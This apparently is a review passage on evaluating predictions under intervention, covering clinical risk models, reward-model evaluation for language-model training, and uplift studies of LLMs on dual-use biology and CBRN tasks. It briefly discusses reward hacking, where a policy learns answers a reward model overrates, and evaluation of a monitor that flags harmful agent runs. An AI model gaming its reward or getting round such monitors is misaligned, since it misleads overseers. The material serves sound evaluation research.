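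They then applied the method to heart disease in 4,149 Americans, some of whom began taking statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) during ten years of follow-up. Both models used the same predictors, but one was weighted to predict risk without statins.

| Score | Brier, ordinary model | Brier, weighted model | AUC, ordinary model | AUC, weighted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes | 0.069 | 0.072 | 0.710 | 0.708 |
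| No statins, outcome model | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.719 | 0.727 |
| No statins, weighting | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.753 | 0.778 |
| No statins, doubly robust | 0.090 | 0.087 | 0.740 | 0.751 |

The recorded outcomes slightly favour the ordinary model, and all three estimates for a world without statins favour the weighted one, but the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each score. The three methods also disagree about the size of the scores, so at least one of the auxiliary models is probably wrong. It is encouraging that all three estimates favour the weighted model, but this isn't strong evidence that it is better.

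### Strategies that last over time

Patients often start or stop treatment long after a model has made its prediction. In *Prediction under interventions*, Keogh and van Geloven (2023) handle this by dropping each patient from the evaluation when their treatment departs from the strategy being studied. They give the remaining patients more weight if similar patients tended to be dropped. The weighted data represent a population in which everyone followed the strategy, and analysts can use them to compute calibration, AUC and the Brier score.

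A simpler approach scores only the people who followed the strategy. In Keogh and van Geloven's simulations, this approach made a correct model of untreated risk look miscalibrated, overstated its AUC, and gave it a worse Brier score than a constant prediction. The weighted scores were correct. When the simulations violated the weighting method's assumptions, the weighted scores became biased, but they were less biased than the simpler approach's scores in 58 of 64 comparisons.

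They also evaluated predictions for people on the American waiting list for liver transplants, using data on 43,190 people. The outcome was death within three years, or removal from the list in that time because of worsening health.

| | No transplant | Transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 54.1% | 11.7% |
| Observed risk divided by predicted risk | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.55 |

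The predictions of risk with a transplant can still be useful despite their low AUC. Their average is nearly right, and the AUC is low partly because they differ little between patients. Predicted benefit therefore varies mainly because patients' risk without a transplant varies. If the predictions are right, a good predictor of untreated risk is also a fairly good guide to who benefits, unlike in Chen and Oberst's hospital.

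These scores evaluate the predictions for each strategy separately, so they don't show whether the errors cancel in the predicted benefit, as Model Q's did.

A developer faces the same problem with a monitor that predicts which agent runs will end in harm. If staff stop most of the runs it flags, few of those runs end in harm, and the monitor seems to raise false alarms. Weighting can correct this only if some flagged runs continue. The developer could safely let a random share of them finish in an isolated environment.

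### Reward models as teachers

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, then use its scores to train a language model, called the policy. The standard test is accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. This is essentially an AUC that compares only answers to the same prompt, and like AUC it depends only on the order of the scores. But developers want to know how much training with the reward model will improve the policy.

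Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that this also depends on reward variance, which is how much the rewards differ among the answers the policy is likely to give. The reason is visible in the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number for each possible answer. Training changes the number for answer y in proportion to

π(y) × (r(y) − r̄),

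where π(y) is the probability of the answer, r(y) its reward and r̄ the policy's average reward. If all the likely answers have nearly the same reward, every change is close to zero and the policy hardly learns.

Take a policy that writes good answers half the time and mediocre ones the other half, and almost never writes gibberish.

| Reward for | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.51 | 0.90 |
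| Mediocre answer | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Gibberish | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Initial push towards good answers | 0.005 | 0.20 |

Reward model 1 is perfectly accurate, but it pushes the policy towards good answers only a fortieth as strongly as reward model 2 does, because it uses most of its range to penalise gibberish that this policy doesn't write. If the starting policy were weaker, and wrote mediocre answers half the time and gibberish the other half, reward model 1 would train it much better than reward model 2, which would push it towards gibberish. No single accuracy figure can rank the two reward models correctly for both policies.

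Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to the reward variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound tenfold. For the simple kind of policy above, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one, and that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy. These proofs assume that each training step is calculated exactly, whereas real training estimates it from samples.

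To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. A separate high-quality reward model replaced human judgement as the true reward. Five of the reward models differed in the share of their training data that came from the policy's own answers ("on-policy") rather than a public dataset ("off-policy"). The sixth was made by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate but had low variance.

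| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. Its correlation with a simple average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. The policy improved more slowly when trained on the compressed reward than when trained on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes, training on one imperfect substitute for the true reward improved the policy more than training on the true reward itself.

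The negative correlation for on-policy accuracy is largely due to the compressed reward, which Razin and colleagues built to separate accuracy from variance. The five reward models trained in the usual way have the same ranking by on-policy accuracy as by variance, so an evaluator choosing among them could have used either. Selecting by off-policy accuracy would have picked the model with the lowest variance and the lowest on-policy accuracy. Which answers accuracy was measured on therefore mattered at least as much here as the choice of accuracy as the score.

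Accuracy also becomes more important as training continues. With an inaccurate reward model, the policy eventually learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates (reward hacking), and the true reward levels off or falls. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every starting policy. It produced the largest gains in its own reward, but not in the true reward. Which of the four worked best depended on the starting policy.

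### Choosing answers and training on them

A reward model can also improve answers without further training of the language model. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the rewards matters. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this use.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared benchmark accuracy with results in both uses. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

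In a test of best-of-N selection, 113 reward models chose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, on seven benchmarks other than RewardBench 2. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87. If both quantities were normally distributed, the score would put about 84% of pairs of reward models in the right order, which is a Kendall's tau of 0.67. The 113 models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The score would probably be less informative for a developer choosing among the top few.

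Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Reward models with very low benchmark scores tended to produce poor policies. But among reward models that suited the policy, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Each result came from the best checkpoint across several training settings, which may have hidden some differences. Benchmark scores in this range rank the reward models poorly, but choosing by them does little harm because the candidates perform almost equally well in use.

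Choosing a reward model by its benchmark score works badly when some candidates were built from a different line of models than the policy. These candidates often had top scores, but training with them produced much worse policies. A mismatch between the prompts used to train the reward model and those used in PPO also lowered performance. Malik and colleagues found that other reward benchmarks have the same limitation. They recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to the base model of one's own policy, instead of using the high-scoring model directly.

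Best-of-N selection is nearly the same task as the benchmark, because in both the reward model picks the best of several fixed answers. PPO is less similar because it depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order. It also changes the policy, so the reward model soon has to score answers unlike those used to measure its accuracy.

### Novices on written tasks

Benchmarks of dangerous knowledge test an AI system alone, but the risk often depends on what people can do with its help. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), treats benchmarks and human uplift studies as different methods. Uplift studies compare people who have the AI system with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.

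Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared language models' own accuracy with the effect of giving people access to them, using the same questions. The participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments and could spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several language models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. Access to the models raised participants' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% after adjustment. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times the accuracy (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the interval is for an odds ratio, and the accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold.

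The table gives the scores they report for six of the eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Models alone | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | – | 0.222 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.411 | 0.310 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 0.253 | 0.492 | 0.325 |
| LAB-Bench | – | 0.422 | 0.605 | – |
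| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 0.278 | 0.107 | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | – | – |

On most benchmarks, the best model working alone outscored novices who had access to models. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored almost twice as high. Many participants checked the models' answers or were unsure which model to believe, and some probably rejected correct answers. A model's own score therefore doesn't directly give the score of a person using it. Models did better on the molecular biology test than on the pathogen test, but novices using them did much worse on the molecular biology test than on the pathogen test.

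Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, is the main exception. Novices with models scored 0.278, compared with an average of 0.107 and a best score of 0.211 for models alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. However, the researchers stopped collecting data for this exam early because a few participants had found questions from it online. The novices could also search the internet, while the models working alone answered in a single attempt.

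The lack of uplift on Long-Form Virology is also weak evidence. Both groups received the key scientific paper, which left less for a model to add, and the researchers accidentally omitted part of the instructions.

The overall effect is large, but its precision depends on a small group. Ten people did all the multiple-choice and short-answer tasks, alternating between working with and without models. Alternating controls for differences in ability, but the order was fixed rather than random. Another 47 people did the longer coding and problem-solving tasks under one condition each. Participants knew whether they had models, which may have affected their effort.

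### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a similar generation of models in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to internet access alone or internet access plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They chose the models for their strong scores on biology benchmarks and ran them without safety classifiers. Participants worked on five tasks over eight weeks without instruction, and the main outcome was whether they completed a specific set of three.

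Four of 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of 76 without them (6.6%) succeeded. This is no evidence of uplift, but it doesn't rule uplift out, because the confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

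Other outcomes were more favourable to the models. On one task, growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059). People with models also tended to get further through each task. A statistical model combining all five tasks estimated that access makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but this analysis was not part of the original plan.

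Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why strong benchmark scores did not lead to a clear effect. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. On one task, the models often recommended incorrect materials, and people using them requested the right materials no more often than people without them. Manual skills may also be easier to learn from a demonstration. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

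They also found that people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. This is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison because participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions. The interval for the odds ratio, 0.71 to 2.73, is also consistent with a considerable benefit from heavier use.

The two studies are consistent, because written answers are close to what a language model produces, whereas laboratory work adds steps a person has to carry out. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore have a large effect on written tasks and an uncertain effect in the laboratory. Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so neither reliably estimates the uplift from today's stronger models.

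### Expert-level output without confirmed uplift

Good output from people using a model doesn't prove uplift either. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, with and without a model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them, which reduces the risk that grading errors differed between the groups. They rated some of the plans written with a model as equivalent to expert instruction, but the study confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain.

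The study estimates the effect of using a model to write a plan from scratch by comparing different people. It separately estimates the effect of using a model to revise an existing plan by comparing the same people's plans on two days. No group revised its plans without a model, so some of the measured improvement in revision could come from the extra day of work.

The choice of task also limits what a trial can detect. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave ten people with no laboratory experience a three-day task. On the first attempt, three of five people with ChatGPT o1 completed it, compared with one of five who had only the internet. Without any uplift, chance alone would produce a gap this large in the model's favour about one time in four. The researchers also helped people who got stuck. They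 recommend tasks that few people can complete without AI. Hong and colleagues' trial shows that a task can also be too hard, because if almost nobody succeeds even with AI, there is little difference to measure.

### Comparing the uplift from different models

Testing whether benchmark scores predict uplift requires separate uplift estimates for several models on the same task. Such estimates are rare. According to Zhang and colleagues, most existing studies measured the effect of only one model. Their own study and Hong and colleagues' trial offered several models, but participants could switch freely between them, so the results measure the effect of access to the whole set. Comparing single-model studies would not isolate differences between models, because the studies' tasks and participants also differ.

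Sample size is one reason for the shortage. Suppose each person attempts one task, and access to a model raises the success rate from 5% to 17%. With about 52 people per group, this effect equals two standard errors. If a second model raises the rate to 22%, researchers need about 500 people per model to show by the same standard that it helps more than the first. They can reduce the number of people needed by giving each person many tasks, or by measuring partial progress as Hong and colleagues did. They would also have to assign each participant to one model at random, because the more capable participants might otherwise choose the model with the better benchmark score.
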